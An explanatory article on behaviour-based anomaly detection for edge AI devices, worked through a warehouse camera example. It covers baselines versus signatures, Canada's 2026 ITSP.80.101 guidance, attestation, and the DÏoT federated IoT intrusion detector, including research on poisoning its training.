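# Behaviour-based detection for AI-enabled edge devices

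## Edge AI devices and detection by behaviour

An edge AI device is a device that runs a trained model on or near the place where the data arises. Phones that transcribe speech without sending it anywhere belong here, and so do factory gateways that judge the sound of a motor and cameras that pick out people. Engineers usually train the model in a data centre, load it onto the device and send updates later, so most of these devices still lean on a cloud service for something. That is why the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, in guidance that took effect in July 2026, defines edge AI by local inference and decision-making more than by independence from the cloud. (An inference is one run of the model on one input.)

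Edge AI devices are hard to protect. Many are mounted on outside walls or kept in unlocked cabinets, where strangers can touch them, and those that spend long periods offline get security patches late. Behaviour-based detection is one response. It records a device's normal behaviour and flags departures from it, whether or not the attack is already known.

### One frame through a camera

The camera and figures in this example are invented, but the parts are ordinary. A networked camera with a built-in person detector is mounted above the back door of a warehouse and takes ten pictures a second. A signal processor turns the image sensor's raw readings into a colour picture, and software shrinks the picture to the model's input size. An accelerator, a chip built for neural-network arithmetic, then runs the model in about 40 milliseconds, producing probabilities for "person", "vehicle" and "empty".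 A short rule sends an alert if "person" gets at least 0.8 in three consecutive frames and it is night. The alert crosses the network to a recorder in the office, and a guard's phone buzzes.

The inference rate is how many times the model runs per unit of time, which in this chain is ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour. Latency is the time from an input to the result that depends on it.

*From Sensors to Silicon* (Darvishi, 2026) traces the output of an edge AI device back through sensor, preprocessing, model, processor, memory, power supply, temperature and network, and points out that a disturbance in one layer can pass through several others before anyone notices it at the output. For example, if the camera overheats in the sun, its processor may slow down so much that each inference takes 400 milliseconds. Someone who runs past in one second then appears in two or three analysed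 frames instead of ten. The rule may never reach its count of three, so no alert goes out, even though the model itself is as good as before.

### Signatures and baselines

A signature is a fixed pattern that identifies a known attack. For example, FortiGuard Labs' *Telnet.Default.Credentials* matches attempts to log in over telnet, an old protocol for remote control, with usernames and passwords that manufacturers hard-code into devices. Mirai, a family of malware that hijacks cameras and routers to form botnets (networks of hijacked devices controlled by one operator), sometimes spreads by trying these logins.

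A baseline is a recorded or declared description of normal behaviour that a detector compares with new behaviour. The warehouse camera's baseline might be that it connects to the recorder and one time server, accepts a short telnet session from the installer's laptop once a week, and uploads about 600 megabytes an hour.

If malware gets onto the installer's laptop and tries the factory password on the camera, the signature catches it at the first attempt. The baseline misses it because a short telnet session from that laptop is normal and nobody included passwords in the description.

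The reverse case has happened, to cameras made by Edimax. They had a flaw, now listed as CVE-2025-1316, that let an attacker slip commands into a settings request. Akamai, a network company that studied the attacks, found a botnet exploiting the flaw since at least May 2024. SC Media UK's *Attacks Exploiting Edimax IP Camera Zero-Day Ongoing For Nearly a Year* adds that demonstration code had been available since June 2023. A signature for this flaw could not exist until some defender had described it. But the injected command made the camera fetch a file from an outside server, and a camera that has only ever talked to a recorder and a time server does not do that. A baseline of destinations should have flagged the connection. (This is an inference from how the attack works; neither account reports a baseline that caught it. The intruders also tried default passwords, so a password signature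 might have stopped some of them at the door.)

Besides unknown flaws, signatures can miss new variants of old attacks and attacks that use encryption or encoding to hide the telltale pattern, according to *Network Traffic Signature Analysis*, an entry in MITRE D3FEND's public catalogue of defensive techniques. A baseline avoids much of this problem because it concerns an attack's consequences. *Securing Manufacturing Industrial Control Systems* (McCarthy, Powell and colleagues, 2020) describes the monitor as searching for evidence of a compromise rather than for the attack.

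The idea goes back to Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. Denning hypothesised that exploiting a weakness in a computer involves using it abnormally, so intrusions can be detected by looking for abnormal use. The model keeps statistical profiles of how users and programs behave and compares each new activity record with them. One of its tests uses only the mean and standard deviation (the typical spread) of past observations, and flags any new value more than *d* standard deviations from the mean. If the camera's hourly upload has a mean of 600 megabytes and a standard deviation of 40, then *d* = 4 gives a normal range of 440 to 760. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/*d*² of the values fall outside this range, or 1 in 16 here, whatever the shape of the distribution. If the values follow a bell curve, only about 1 in 16,000 do, so an estimate of the false-alarm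 rate can depend heavily on the assumed shape.

Denning had shared computers with many users in mind. A camera is arguably an easier subject than a person at a terminal, because it does the same task all day. The division between the two methods has lasted. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), from the US standards institute NIST, calls them signature-based and anomaly-based detection. It is still the final version, because a 2012 draft revision was never finalised.

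Baselines also have weaknesses. If malware is already in the camera when recording starts, its traffic becomes part of the baseline. If the baseline keeps adapting, an intruder can stay within it by raising activity a little each week. Firmware updates that come twice a year will look like attacks if none occurred during the recording period.

### Network, host and model

An operator can watch the camera from its network traffic, from the host (the computer inside the casing) or from the model.

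Network traffic is the easiest data to collect. Sánchez Sánchez, Jorquera Valero and colleagues (2020) observe in *A Survey on Device Behavior Fingerprinting* that almost every device has a network interface and one gateway can cover many devices. Encryption usually hides the contents, so most of the methods in their survey use packet headers and flow statistics to see which devices communicate, when and how much. This is enough to show the Edimax camera fetching its file, but not to show a blinded lens, since a camera streaming a black picture may keep sending packets to the usual address on the usual schedule. One device can also impersonate another on the network.

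Software on the host can record running processes, processor load, memory use and the calls that programs make to the operating system. Hardware performance counters, which are processor registers that count events such as executed instructions and cache misses, give more detail. This monitoring can detect an unfamiliar process that uses a third of the processor, even if it has not yet sent a packet. But the counters differ between processor models, legitimate software updates change the readings, and constant measurement uses resources that are scarce on a small device. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues add the more basic problem that an attack on the device may also affect the monitor running on it. A power meter on the supply cable avoids this problem but provides only one coarse measurement.

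Monitoring at the model records its outputs, the number of inferences and their timing. Of the three places to monitor, only this one gives a direct view of the camera's actual work. For example, someone can mislead the model by taping a printed pattern to a wall in front of the camera, without touching any software. The traffic and the process list may then look healthy while the share of frames marked "person" drops. Model monitoring can miss a botnet program that uses the camera's connection at night but leaves the accelerator alone, because the program may not change any inferences. Model telemetry (the measurements that the device reports about its own operation) also has the same weakness as host monitoring, because an intruder who controls the reporting software can send last week's numbers.

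McCarthy and colleagues tested four commercial detection products, one at a time, in a laboratory with a simulated chemical plant and a pair of robot arms tending simulated machines. The test scenarios show how the products differed in where they observed the system. One product listened on the network switches, and its scenarios included files being sent to the internet. Another had agents on the computers themselves, and its scenarios included an inserted USB stick and disabled anti-virus software. Another analysed stored process data, and its scenarios included an inspection station that rejected every part. The station ran no model, but a stuck verdict is the kind of fault that can be seen in a model's outputs and may not be visible in packet headers.

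### Probabilities, confidence and entropy

The person detector first computes a raw score for each class. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: raise *e* to the power of each score, then divide by the sum, so that the results add up to 1. Scores of 3.0, 0.1 and 0.1 for person, vehicle and empty become 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. (Real detectors return such a list for every box they draw in the picture. One list per frame is enough here.)

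Confidence is the probability that the model assigns to its top answer, 0.90 in this case. Entropy measures how far the probability is spread over the whole list. With probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ it is

H = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ log₂ *p*ₙ),

in bits. It is zero when one class has everything and, for three classes, reaches its maximum of 1.58 when each has a third.

| Frame | Person | Vehicle | Empty | Confidence | Entropy (bits) |
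|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Dusk, two candidates | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Dusk, no clear rival | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.37 |
| Smeared lens | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.56 |

Both dusk frames have the same confidence, and only the entropy separates them.

Both numbers are easy to collect from a device in the field because no one needs to know the right answer, but they don't measure correctness. If a fox walks up to the door, the model still has to divide its probability among person, vehicle and empty, and it could give "person" 0.95. The fox is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the model's training data. Models often have low confidence on such inputs, but not always. It therefore helps to look beyond single frames to the output distribution, which is how the answers and confidences are spread over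 many inferences. A change in this distribution relative to a reference period is called an output shift.

### Thresholds and error rates

Turning a measure such as entropy into an alarm requires choosing a threshold, the value above which the detector raises the alarm. Suppose the warehouse operator averages the entropy over each hour for 220 hours, then works out which hours were abnormal. Each hour is a window, a run of consecutive observations that the test considers together.

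| Mean entropy over the hour (bits) | Normal hours | Abnormal hours |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 160 | 2 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 30 | 4 |
| 0.9 to 1.2 | 8 | 6 |
| Above 1.2 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 200 | 20 |

With the threshold at 0.9, the detector flags 14 of the 20 abnormal hours, so its detection rate (the share of abnormal cases it flags) is 70%. It also flags 10 of the 200 normal hours, so its false-positive rate (the share of normal cases it flags) is 5%. Raising the threshold to 1.2 lowers the false-positive rate to 1% and the detection rate to 40%. Lowering it to 0.6 raises the false-positive rate to 20% and the detection rate to 90%. Accuracy is a poor guide to performance here because a detector that never flags anything is right in 200 of the 220 hours, or 91%.

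Researchers often want a single figure that doesn't depend on the threshold, usually AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve joins the points that show the detection rate against the false-positive rate at each threshold. For this table the area is 0.904, which means that a randomly chosen abnormal hour has a 90.4% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen normal one, counting a tie as half. Random guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect detector would get 1.

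However, AUROC can overstate how useful a detector is in practice. Of that 0.904, 0.76 comes from the part of the curve where the false-positive rate is above 20%, and no operator would accept a rate that high. Even a 5% rate means more than one false alarm a day from a single camera, and the total grows with the size of the fleet.

### Compromise, fault or a changed world

Suppose the camera's confidence drops overnight from around 0.9 to around 0.6. An intruder may have replaced the model file, which would be a compromise. Condensation may have got into the lens, which would be a fault. Or the device may be working properly, but snow has changed the yard so that it no longer looks like the training images.

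Darvishi calls this cross-layer ambiguity. A fall in confidence can come from sensor noise, unfamiliar input, malicious software, corrupted accelerator state or heat, and a rise in latency can come from a failing part or a busier scene. Each cause needs a different remedy. A worn-out sensor needs a spare, a mismatched model needs adaptation, a device with suspected malware needs isolation, and a corrupted accelerator needs a reset. Even when the detector correctly flags a problem, the wrong remedy can leave the original failure in place or make it worse.

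Power engineers face the same problem. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems of solar panels and batteries, where an anomaly detector reports that something is abnormal but not what caused it. Operators who mistake an attack for a fault then repair equipment while the intruder remains in the system. Faults can also be hard to identify. In weak sunlight, for example, a short circuit in a solar array may produce too little current to melt the fuse. According to Ahsan and colleagues, teams of industry analysts currently determine the cause by combining physical measurements with software logs, which is slow and done largely by hand. Their method automates part of this work.

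Some designers let the detector adjust itself when conditions change. *Real-Time Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Industrial IoT Environments* (2026) describes such a design for factory robots that use visual object detection to pick up components. A separate program tracks the rate of anomalies. If the rate keeps rising, the system treats this as a change in conditions, collects new data and adjusts the detector to match. This makes sense when the cause is harmless, such as snow. But an intruder who steps up activity week by week can produce the same rising rate, and the adjustment would then make the intrusion part of the baseline.

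## The Canadian Cyber Centre's 2026 guidance on edge AI

Behaviour-based detection is the first item in ITSP.80.101, the edge AI guidance that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (the Cyber Centre) published on 15 July 2026. The Cyber Centre argues that attackers can use AI to attack faster, more often and in ways that change to evade fixed rules. The guidance extends the Cyber Centre's *Top 10 artificial intelligence security actions*, a list for all kinds of AI, to edge devices.

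### Rules for specialists and for small organisations

The Cyber Centre gives security specialists and smaller organisations separate lists of recommendations. It advises specialists to build a baseline for each device class in their security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects logs from many machines and raises alerts. A device class is a group of devices that should behave alike, such as one camera model running one firmware version. Specialists should then write detection rules for shifts in the output distribution, unusual protocol use and sudden changes in inference rate. Network traffic is enough for the protocol rule, but the other two need data from the model.

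The Cyber Centre advises smaller organisations to switch on the antivirus or similar protection that comes with their equipment, let the firewall flag odd traffic, and start with basic rules that detect, for example, new outbound connections or spikes in processor load. When one of these rules fires, the system should automatically quarantine the device by cutting it off from the network.

For the warehouse camera, the connection rule is a good start because it would catch a download like the one in the Edimax attacks. The processor rule is weaker. A firmware update can cause a spike, and malware that uses a steady 15% of the processor may never cause one.

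### The telemetry

Rules like these depend on what the device reports. The Cyber Centre wants every operator to collect login events, resource use, connection problems and errors, along with data from the model. Specialists should also define a telemetry schema, a fixed list of fields that each device fills in. For one minute of the warehouse camera's afternoon, the main fields might look like this (the values are invented):

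| Field | Reading | What a change could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Inference count | 600 | Overheating, a crashed program, extra work |
| Mean confidence | 0.91 | Unfamiliar scene, dirty lens, altered model |
| Median latency | 41 ms | Heat, or another program on the accelerator |
| Firmware hash | As approved | Update or tampering |
| Model hash | As approved | Update or tampering |
| Attestation result | Passed at 06:00 | Altered software, or a fault in the check |
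| Sensor health | Brightness and contrast normal | Covered lens, failing sensor |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, even slightly, the hash comes out different.

Some devices lose their connection for hours or days, so the Cyber Centre asks specialists to have devices sign their logs, buffer them, and send them to the SIEM when they can. The camera signs each record with a secret key, which lets the SIEM check that the record was signed with that key and hasn't been changed since. (This digital signature is unrelated to an attack signature.) Buffering takes little storage if the camera sends summaries. One 500-byte record a minute comes to 720 kilobytes a day, or about 22 megabytes a month, whereas a log of every inference would have 864,000 entries a day.

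Signing the records doesn't prevent all tampering. Unless the records carry sequence numbers, an intruder could delete one undetected, because the signatures on the others would remain valid. If malware controls the program that counts inferences, the camera will sign a false count. A rate rule also has to use the time at which the camera made each record. When the camera reconnects after a day offline, 1,440 buffered one-minute records arrive together, and a rule based on arrival time would count a day's inferences as happening within a few seconds.

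### Attestation

Attestation is a procedure by which a device gives another machine evidence of the software it is running. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set out the general design. On the warehouse camera it could work like this:

1. When the camera starts, code in read-only memory computes a hash of the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. The bootloader then does the same for the core of the operating system. The chain can continue to the person detector and its model file, with each program measuring the next one before starting it.
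2. A server called the verifier sends the camera a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once.
3. A protected part of the camera signs the hashes together with the nonce, using a key that ordinary software on the camera cannot read. An intruder can't simply resend last week's answer, because last week's nonce was different.
4. The verifier compares the hashes with reference values, typically from the manufacturer, and passes its result to whichever machine has to decide whether to trust the camera. This might be the network switch, which can refuse to connect it.

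This is stronger than an ordinary hash in the telemetry, because if the camera's main software computes its own hash, malware in that software can report the approved value.

The nonce shows only when the camera signed the evidence. The hashes inside may date from the last restart. Birkholz and colleagues also point out that a device's state can change immediately after it produces evidence. If the camera restarts at six in the morning and an intruder breaks into the running detector at noon without changing any files, the hashes will still be correct.

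A matching hash is also weak evidence of a file's quality. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) gives the example of approved software that loads a poisoned model. It recommends also checking provenance, which is evidence of where each component came from and how it was built.

Attestation can't detect a printed pattern taped to the warehouse wall, because the pattern doesn't change any software. But it can help explain an alarm, such as an overnight drop in confidence. If the model hash has changed, someone has replaced the file or installed an update without telling the security team. If every hash matches, it makes more sense to check the lens and the yard first, although an attack in memory is still possible.

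It also avoids one weakness of learned baselines, which can come to treat an intruder's changes as normal. In the design Microsoft recommends, approved updates come through a trusted build system, so a change made on site shows up as a mismatch.

### From review to isolation

The Cyber Centre wants the response to depend on how serious the event is. A failed integrity check or a dangerous change in behaviour should trigger immediate action, while staff can review smaller anomalies later. If every anomaly raised an urgent alert, staff might start to ignore the alerts. The Centre suggests automatic actions such as rate limiting (capping how much a device can do or send in a given time), isolation and switching to a fail-safe mode. These should keep working when cloud security services are unreachable.

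For the warehouse camera, a small drop in confidence might go on a list for review the next morning, and a failed attestation might lead to isolation within seconds. But full isolation also stops the alerts to the guard, so a burglar who knows how to trigger the isolation rule could get the security system to disconnect the camera. A milder quarantine would block every connection except the one to the recorder, but would leave the recorder exposed to a compromised camera.

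The guidance partly covers this problem in its advice on fail-safes. Operators should work out what happens if the AI fails and have a fallback that doesn't rely on it. In the warehouse this could be a simple motion sensor on the door.

### Three rules for the warehouse camera

ITSP.80.101 doesn't specify a statistical test, window or threshold for its three detection rules, and it doesn't define a device class. Some of this vagueness is unavoidable in a document that covers cash machines, medical implants and autonomous tractors. But two operators can both follow the guidance while one gets an alarm every hour and the other never gets any.

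The rules below are an illustration of the choices that remain. The numbers are invented and don't come from the Cyber Centre.

| Rule | Window | Alarm | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output shift | One hour, compared with the same hour of the week over the past four weeks | Distance above 0.15 in two consecutive hours | Someone looks at the picture |
| Unusual protocol | One connection | Anything outside the permitted list | Firewall blocks the connection |
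| Inference rate | One minute | Below 570 or above 630 inferences in three consecutive minutes | Someone checks temperature, running programs and hashes |

The distance in the output rule is half the sum of the absolute differences between the answers' shares. Suppose that between two and three on a Tuesday afternoon the model usually labels 20% of frames "person", 10% "vehicle" and 70% "empty". This Tuesday the shares are 2%, 8% and 90%. The differences are 18, 2 and 20 percentage points, so the distance is 0.20, and a second hour like this would raise the alarm. The operator picked 0.15 because only 3 of the last 672 hours went above it, never two in a row. (There are also formal statistical tests for this kind of comparison.)

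This rule works badly at night. If 99.5% of frames are normally "empty" and someone covers the lens, the model may well label every frame "empty", and the distance is then only 0.005. The operator would need the sensor-health reading to notice. This is a serious gap for a burglar alarm, and lowering the threshold enough to detect a covered lens would produce false alarms nearly every day.

The protocol rule lists the camera's usual connections with the recorder, the time server and the installer's laptop as permitted. The rule needs no statistics and can act on the first packet. It misses password attempts from the installer's laptop and data that an intruder hides inside ordinary-looking time requests. Limiting time requests to one a minute would at least slow the hidden transfer.

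The rate rule is simple because the camera runs its model at the same rate day and night. If overheating slows each inference to 400 milliseconds, the count drops to 150 a minute and the alarm comes after three minutes. A phone that transcribes speech runs its model only when someone talks, so fixed limits like these would not work for it.

On a device that accepts inputs from other machines, a jump in the inference rate can also be a sign that someone is stealing the model. In its general list of AI security actions, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that attackers can send a model many queries and train a copy on the answers. The camera's rule would miss some misuse, however, because each inference keeps the accelerator busy for only 40 of every 100 milliseconds. An intruder could run another model in the remaining 60 without changing the detector's count. To catch this, the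 operator would have to compare the count with measurements from the hardware.

Choosing the class is perhaps the hardest part. A second camera of the same model, with the same firmware, might hang in a busy corridor where 60% of frames contain a person. The two cameras can share a protocol baseline because both communicate with the same recorder. (The research system DÏoT learns one such traffic baseline for each device type.) But a shared baseline for outputs would be wrong for both. An operator may therefore need one set of classes for network traffic and another for model outputs, something the guidance doesn't discuss.

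### Advice for operational technology

The closest comparable document is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies, including the Cyber Centre. Operational technology means programmable systems that sense or change the physical world, such as the controllers in a water plant.

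CISA and its partners ask operators to log the inputs and outputs of AI components and to set safe operating bounds. In their example, a model predicts when equipment will need maintenance, and the operator checks the predicted downtimes for outliers using statistical process control, a family of methods that usually work much like Denning's standard-deviation test. This is more specific than anything in the Canadian guidance, although it also lacks a window or threshold. CISA and its partners also tell operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives, whereas the Cyber Centre mentions only reducing noise and alert fatigue. The comparison matters because real attacks are rare, so even a small false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections.

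The Canadian guidance is more specific about the device itself than the guidance from CISA and its partners, who do not ask for attestation results or inference counts and discuss latency mainly in terms of whether AI can meet a plant's timing requirements. The two documents also differ on inputs. The Cyber Centre asks operators to watch for changing input patterns, and its telemetry schema includes sensor health but not the inputs themselves. A factory can easily log a pressure reading next to the model's answer, but a camera's input is a picture, possibly of a person. Leaving out the inputs therefore seems sensible for cameras, though investigators may later need the pictures.

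CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, from April 2026, is more explicit about baselines. Zero trust is an approach to security that assumes intruders may already be inside the network. The document distinguishes between baselines that a statistical model learns and specifications, in which engineers define the range of valid behaviour. The camera's output rule is a learned baseline, and its list of permitted connections is a specification. CISA says learned baselines work well in industrial plants, but the learning period must include every mode of operation. Four weeks of recordings from the warehouse could easily miss the annual stocktaking, when people walk around the yard all night.

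The sharpest contrast is over automatic quarantine. CISA warns that isolating industrial systems can disrupt critical processes and cause safety incidents. It advises operators to decide in advance when to disconnect a system and which staff may do it. The earlier principles likewise call for human involvement in critical decisions and a fallback to systems without AI.

Much of this difference comes from the equipment. A shop loses little if its camera is offline for an hour, but suddenly disconnecting a boiler controller could be dangerous. ITSP.80.101 covers industrial gateways as well as shop cameras, yet its list for smaller organisations recommends automatic quarantine with no exception for equipment that controls a physical process. A small factory that followed only this list could stop its production line because of a processor spike. It would find what to prepare first only in the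 later advice on fail-safes.

The argument for automatic action is speed, since an automated attack may be over before anyone reads the alert. In December 2026, CISA also called for faster containment of intrusions by AI agents (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

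## DÏoT: one learned traffic baseline per device type

A home or small office may have a dozen networked devices and nobody to write detection rules for them. *DÏoT* (Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that learns a baseline from the devices' traffic instead. A security gateway, which is also the local router, monitors the devices in one home, and a central service combines what the gateways in many homes have learned. The devices do no monitoring because many lack the memory and processing power.

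### Identifying the device type

When a device joins the network, the gateway first works out which baseline applies to it. DÏoT does this with an earlier method, AuDI, which groups devices by their periodic traffic. AuDI needs about 30 minutes of traffic and finds the right type 98.2% of the time. The types have generic labels such as type#05, so nobody has to tell the system what kind of product each device is.

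DÏoT groups devices into types by their traffic rather than their function. The 33 products in the study fell into 23 types. One type contained a D-Link siren, a smart plug and sensors for doors, motion and water, presumably because these devices share communication software.

Bezawada, Bachani and colleagues (2018) were working on identification at the same time. Their paper, *IoTSense*, distinguished a category (light bulbs), a type (one model of bulb) and an instance (one particular bulb). Their classifier recognised 14 types from about five packets each, with a mean accuracy of 99%.

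### From packets to an alarm

The gateway reduces each packet to seven properties: its direction, the kind of port at each end, its length, its TCP flags (markers that open, acknowledge or close a connection), its protocols, and the time since the previous packet. It records each property coarsely. Length, for example, has nine possible values, one for each of the eight most common lengths for that device type and one for all other lengths. Each combination of the seven properties has its own symbol, so a stream of packets becomes a string of symbols.

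The gateway reads only packet headers, and the seven properties don't include the remote address. If a camera regularly downloads updates from its maker, a malware download from an unfamiliar server might produce similar symbols. The warehouse camera's list of permitted connections would catch that download.

Single symbols are not enough to detect an attack, because normal traffic and Mirai traffic had some symbols in common on Edimax smart plugs. DÏoT therefore analyses the order of symbols with a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory of it. The network learns from normal traffic to predict each symbol from the 20 before it. The gateway treats a packet as anomalous if the network gave its symbol a probability below 0.01, and raises an alarm if more than half of the packets in a window of 250 are anomalous.

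Here is a shorter window of ten packets from the warehouse camera, with invented probabilities. V is a packet of video sent to the recorder, K is the recorder's acknowledgement, and S is the camera's attempt to open a connection to another machine.

| Packet | Symbol | Probability | Anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | V | 0.93 | No |
| 2 | K | 0.88 | No |
| 3 | V | 0.91 | No |
| 4 | S | 0.0004 | Yes |
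| 5 | S | 0.002 | Yes |
| 6 | K | 0.006 | Yes |
| 7 | V | 0.35 | No |
| 8 | S | 0.0007 | Yes |
| 9 | S | 0.003 | Yes |
| 10 | S | 0.004 | Yes |

Six of the ten packets are anomalous, so the alarm goes off. Packet 6 is an ordinary acknowledgement, but it counts as anomalous because it follows two connection attempts, and the training traffic contained nothing like that. If it had not been flagged, the count would be five, exactly half, and there would be no alarm. Nguyen and colleagues saw the same effect on an infected plug. Two malicious packets had probabilities below 1 in 10,000, and the harmless packet after them had a probability below 1 in a million.

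The window is needed because normal traffic occasionally contains improbable packets, and an alarm for each would be a nuisance. However, it also lets malware escape detection if the malware sends so few packets that normal ones outnumber them.

### Separate baselines and pooled data

DÏoT uses separate baselines mainly to limit false alarms. Most home devices do one job and have few functions, so a model of one type can cover nearly everything that type normally does. A single model for all types would have to accept any behaviour that is normal for at least one of them, and it would need more training each time a new product came out. Nguyen and colleagues argue that such a model would be too broad to detect subtle anomalies without raising many false alarms.

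Separate baselines make another problem worse, which is the shortage of data. A smart plug may send only status updates and the occasional answer to a command, so one home could take a long time to collect enough traffic. DÏoT gets round this with federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. This matters in a home, where traffic can reveal people's habits. For each device type it works like this:

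1. The gateway downloads the current model from the central service. The very first model is random.
2. It trains the model on traffic from its own devices of that type.
3. It sends back the model's new weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
4. The service averages the weights from all the gateways, counting each gateway in proportion to its amount of data, and sends out the result for the next round.

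Suppose three homes contribute 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 packets and arrive at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for one of the weights. The shared value is then 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44.

For two Edimax plugs, the false alarms disappeared with less than 25 hours of training traffic. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that ten homes would need to supply only 2.5 hours each. When they divided the training data among 15 simulated homes in another test, the detection rate fell from 95.6% to 94.1%, and there were still no false alarms. But the simulated homes were portions of one data set, so they probably differed less from one another than real homes do.

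### The Mirai tests

The researchers recorded normal behaviour by operating the 33 products in a laboratory and putting 14 devices into real homes for a week. Five devices were vulnerable to Mirai: two D-Link cameras, two Edimax plugs and a router. The researchers infected these in the laboratory and recorded each stage of the attack, including ten kinds of flooding attack, in which the device bombards a target with traffic.

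| Stage | Packets per second | Windows flagged | Mean time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for orders | 0.05 | 33.3% | 68 minutes |
| Preparing the device | 427 | 100% | 0.52 seconds |
| Infection | 721 | 93.5% | 0.27 seconds |
| Scanning for other victims | 753 | 100% | 0.17 seconds |
| Flooding | 1,413 | 89.0% | 0.09 seconds |

The paper's main results are a detection rate of 95.6%, a mean detection time of 257 milliseconds and no false alarms during the week in real homes. The detection rate is an average over the four active stages, and including the waiting stage would lower it to 83.1%.

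The rate also counts windows rather than whole attacks. A flood fills more than five windows a second, so missing one window in nine delays the alarm by a fraction of a second. The waiting stage is the main weakness, because a device can belong to a botnet for weeks before it receives an order. The result for the preparation stage may be the most useful. The alarm came after 223 packets on average, and Mirai sends about 900 before it uploads its program, so a gateway could block the attack before the malware arrives.

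The attacks covered only three of the 23 device types and one malware family, so the evidence is narrower than the headline result suggests. The researchers also used the same attack recordings to choose the thresholds and to measure the detection rate, which tends to inflate the measured rate.

The false-alarm test has a similar limit. DÏoT trained each model on three quarters of the data and tested it on the rest, so the models had already seen traffic from the same week. Zero false alarms in that week's roughly 9,100 windows is a good result, but it is compatible with a true average of up to about three a week across the 14 devices (the usual 95% bound for an event that hasn't yet occurred).

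Speed could be a problem too. A laptop took 0.59 milliseconds to score each packet, or about 1,700 packets a second, which is not much more than one flooding device produces. A cheap home router would presumably be slower, but the paper gives no timing for one.

### One model for all types

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a single model on all the traffic from the real homes, which covered ten device types. It detected 97.2% of attack windows, compared with 95.6% for the separate models, but the false-positive rate rose from 0% to 0.67%. In this experiment, the only advantage of separate models was fewer false alarms.

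The paper estimates that a false alarm rate of 0.67% would mean around eight false alarms a day. That is about right, since the week's 2.29 million packets make 9,147 windows, and 0.67% of those is 61 a week, or nearly nine a day. The paper also says a home with dozens of devices could have hundreds of false alarms a day, but this doesn't follow from its figures. Nearly nine alarms a day across fourteen devices is about 0.6 per device, so 50 similar devices would produce about 31. No household would put up with 31 a day either, so the paper's practical conclusion still holds.

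The comparison gives only one result for each design. A stricter threshold might have removed many of the shared model's false alarms at the cost of its extra detections. Nor did the researchers vary the number of types, though they expect a shared model to get worse as that number grows. (Later experiments compare shared, per-class and per-device baselines in more detail.)

### Clean devices and poisoned data

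DÏoT's main assumption is that devices are clean while the system learns their baseline. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a new product leaves the factory uncompromised and that attackers need time to find and exploit a flaw. The assumption seems reasonable for a new product if a day or so of traffic is enough to learn from, but it is less safe for a home that installs the gateway years after the cameras. Pooling helps because the gateway can download a baseline learned in cleaner homes, and an infected camera should stand out against it.

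But DÏoT keeps retraining its models, and bad data can get in during each round. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, including three of DÏoT's authors, tested this risk in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System* (2020). They found that infected devices could slip small amounts of malicious traffic into the training data until the shared model accepted that traffic as normal. The attacker didn't have to break into any gateway, and the corrupted baseline then went out to every home with that device type.

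Two kinds of defence failed in the researchers' tests. One compared the updates from different gateways and discarded the unusual ones, but careful poisoning kept the bad updates close to the good ones. The other limited the size of each update and added random noise, which made the model worse at recognising normal traffic without stopping the attack. The researchers suggested better checks at the central service, filtering of training data at the gateway, and detectors sensitive enough to pick up the injected traffic.

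Several later systems follow these suggestions. *FLAME* (2021) checks updates at the central service. It removes those that point in an unusual direction, shrinks those that are too large, and adds only a little noise. In a test on IoT traffic, this cut the hidden exception's success rate to 0% while accuracy on the model's main task stayed at 100%. *SecureDyn-FL* (2026) also audits updates centrally, and its tests include encrypted poisoned updates.

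*CADeSH* (Meidan, Avraham and colleagues, 2023) filters the training data instead. The system learns only from traffic common to several identical devices, so one infected camera can't easily change the baseline. This is less private than DÏoT because homes have to send records of their traffic to a central server, which DÏoT's gateways never do.

### Other homes, later months and unknown devices

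Much of DÏoT's design is still in use. *An AI-Based Solution for Secure Service Provisioning in IoT* (Arazzi, Cihangiroglu and colleagues, 2026) also uses federated learning to build behavioural fingerprints, and five of its seven packet features closely match DÏoT's. The newer work on fingerprinting mostly casts doubt on DÏoT's assumption that a gateway can reliably identify a device's type.

Device identification works very well on a fixed data set. Taheri and Sengupta (2026), in *Robust Lightweight IoT Device Fingerprinting Under Network Traffic Anomalies*, identified 22 devices from the headers of 200 packets per recording, with accuracies between 97% and 99.9%. Reordered packets made almost no difference. Injected and altered packets did more harm, but accuracy stayed above 96% even with both. Results like these need some care because misleading session identifiers can let a model recognise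 a particular connection instead of the device. *IoT Device Identification with Machine Learning* (Kostas and Kostas, 2026) lists such identifiers among the common errors in these studies.

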